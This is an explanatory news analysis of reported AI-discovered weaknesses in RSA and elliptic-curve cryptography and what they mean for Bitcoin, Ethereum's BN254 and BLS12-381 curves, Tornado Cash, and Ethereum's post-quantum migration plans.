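Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses behind the US warning of 2 December are unrelated to the lattice research and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so formal verification of software can't remove them.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell AI models, supported their account. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his agency.

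None of them named the algorithms. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had also received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If he meant all elliptic curves, that includes Bitcoin's. Nine Bitcoin developers said the next day that they knew of no concrete attack (Halvorsen, 2026, *Buterin*). But they said they had no non-public information, so their statement is weak evidence against a secret discovery.

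Buterin objected to this vagueness and demanded that AI companies clarify which cryptography was at risk, according to a headline on the Spanish news site Observatorio Blockchain. His objection was reasonable, because a developer who doesn't know whether the problem is RSA, all elliptic curves or a few special ones can't decide what to replace first, and a coin owner can't judge whether moving coins is worth the risk.

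The companies are keeping details secret because publishing them would help attackers. Naming the algorithm without the method would reveal less, but attackers would still know where to look. How much that helps them depends on the cost of looking. At $100,000 per search, as with HAWK, trying ten algorithms instead of one costs an extra $900,000, which wouldn't deter a government. If the undisclosed discoveries took far more effort, secrecy would delay attackers longer. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their timelines, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

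### Why Ethereum's curves are more exposed

On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that people should treat the BN254 curve as insecure and advised users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. The same day, Buterin wrote that BLS12-381, the curve used for validators' signatures, was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen, who quotes the post, says Buterin was relying on unverified rumours.

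Unlike Bitcoin's curve, both curves support pairings, the calculations that OpenVM's faulty library was meant to check. A pairing converts the curve's discrete logarithm problem into one over a system of ordinary large numbers, where the number field sieve works. This gives attackers a second way to break these curves, in addition to the direct attack that Bitcoin's curve also faces. A better sieve could therefore weaken RSA, BN254 and BLS12-381 together while leaving Bitcoin's signatures as strong as before.

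Researchers weakened BN254 without AI. Its designers had aimed for about 128 bits of security, but in 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published an improved sieve that cut the estimate to around 100. New projects switched to BLS12-381, whose larger numbers restored most of the lost security, but existing contracts couldn't switch as easily.

Bitcoin's miners, who have spent billions of dollars on special-purpose machines, give a rough idea of what "nation-state reach" means. Together they compute about 10^21 hashes a second, or roughly 2^95 a year. A sieve operation is more complicated than a hash, so this comparison overstates what an attacker could do. BN254, at about 100 bits, is already close to the miners' yearly total. Published estimates put BLS12-381 at about 120 bits or a little more, so an attack would have to remove some 25 bits to bring it within reach, about as much as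 BN254 lost in 2016.

Someone who had read only the public research would rank the curves the same way, so we can't infer from the Foundation's warning what Anthropic and OpenAI found. We also can't infer that Bitcoin's curve is safe, because a method that worked on elliptic curves in general would threaten all three.

An attack that takes a huge amount of computation could still be worthwhile, because most of the sieve's work depends on the number system and an attacker can reuse it for every key in that system. Researchers demonstrated this in 2015 with the Logjam attack on 512-bit numbers. After a week of preparation, they could find each secret in about a minute. Every Ethereum validator uses the same curve and has a visible public key, so one huge calculation could expose all their secret keys.

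Tornado Cash has a similar weakness. Its smart contracts hide who sent money to whom by letting users withdraw with a short proof that they made one of the earlier deposits. The proofs depend on a few secret numbers that the people who set up the system were supposed to delete. Someone who recovered those numbers by breaking BN254 could forge withdrawals and take other users' money. Because the contracts cannot be changed, the attack could succeed even if the calculation took months, and users' only sure protection is to withdraw.

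### Ethereum's migration

Even before these warnings, the Ethereum Foundation had called AI a more pressing danger than quantum computers, mainly because AI can find software flaws and improve known attacks. InternetUA reports that the Foundation doubled its protocol security team and recommended the hash function Keccak-256 for a post-quantum migration that it planned to finish by 2029. Ethereum has used Keccak-256 since its launch in 2015, so the Foundation was recommending a function with a long record over newer ones that require less computation inside proofs.

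That date is hard to reconcile with the mid-2028 target EconoTimes gave for the upgrades, unless the network changes its rules in 2028 and users finish moving afterwards. The warnings have since shortened the schedule by an unknown amount. Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, reports that Buterin says work on post-quantum validation has sped up but gives no date. The successor to BLS12-381 is also undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*.

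The validators' BLS signatures are difficult to replace because many of them can be combined into one, and hash-based signatures don't combine this way. If 30,000 validators vote for the same block, their BLS signatures become a single signature of 96 bytes. The smallest signatures in SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme, are 7,856 bytes each, so 30,000 of them would take 236 megabytes every 12 seconds.

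Ethereum's developers hope to solve this with leanVM, which is unrelated to the proof checker Lean. One computer would check all the signatures and produce a compact proof that they were valid, and the others would check only the proof. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* describes a draft in which computers volunteer for this work. According to the draft, operators with the strongest hardware could end up doing most of it. A mistake in leanVM might let a dishonest operator produce an accepted proof of votes that validators never cast, so leanVM would need the kind of verification that SP1's developers found hard to complete.

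Buterin has also planned for a break that comes before the network is ready. In March 2024 he outlined an emergency rule change for a sudden quantum attack, which would work equally well against a sudden AI attack. The network would undo the blocks added after the thefts began and stop accepting ordinary signatures. Owners would then prove that they know the recovery phrase from which their wallet derived the private key. A thief who had calculated the private key from the public key wouldn't know the phrase, because the wallet hashes the phrase when deriving the key. This could save many people's money, but users would have to agree on the change while the network was under attack, and owners whose wallets create keys in other ways would need a different solution.

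Bitcoin needs that sort of agreement even for an orderly upgrade. In December, Standard Chartered halved its 2027 Bitcoin price forecast to $100,000, warning that decentralised governance could slow the change, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which can each order their engineers to make the change, intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027.

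### Whether Buterin changed his mind

In Halvorsen's account, Buterin went from considering the BLS12-381 curve "comfortably safe" to thinking a government might be able to break it, and he let that judgement affect Ethereum's plans. He relied on rumours, which are weak evidence for a technical conclusion but a reasonable basis for caution, because an unnecessary upgrade would take developers some years of work, whereas users could lose their money if a needed upgrade came too late.

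His view of hash functions seems unchanged since September. Ethereum's new roadmap relies on hashes more than the old one did, and he would be unlikely to support replacing the validators' signatures with something built from hashes alone if he had lost confidence in them.

Buterin's statements can also be reconciled because they addressed different risks. The September estimate concerned hashes and mining, while the later warnings were mainly about lattices and curves with pairings. A person can consistently believe that SHA-256 is safe and BLS12-381 is not. But this doesn't fully excuse the September reply, because Shapira's forecast covered any failure of Bitcoin's security, including its signatures, and the HAWK attack was already public when Buterin answered him.

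His latest comments seem to refine his September view. He expects AI to weaken some algorithms rather than break them, and developers to respond with longer keys that make systems somewhat slower, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*. He has also described a severe cryptographic failure as a single disruption, after which the surviving systems would be stronger. This applies his September position, that the transition is the main problem, to mathematics instead of software.

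One reason Buterin expects AI to weaken cryptography is that it has found faster ways to multiply large numbers and matrices. But a method that is faster in theory can carry so much extra work that it is useless in practice. The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps. A method that took a billion times n^2.25 steps would be faster only when n exceeded 10^12, and nobody could store a matrix that large.

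This is a good reason to doubt that every theoretical advance will become an attack, but it doesn't rule out an overlooked simple method like the one that broke SIKE in an hour. Longer keys would not have protected SIKE and would not protect Bitcoin's curve from a similar discovery. In his reported statements from October to December, Buterin still gave no probability for such a discovery.
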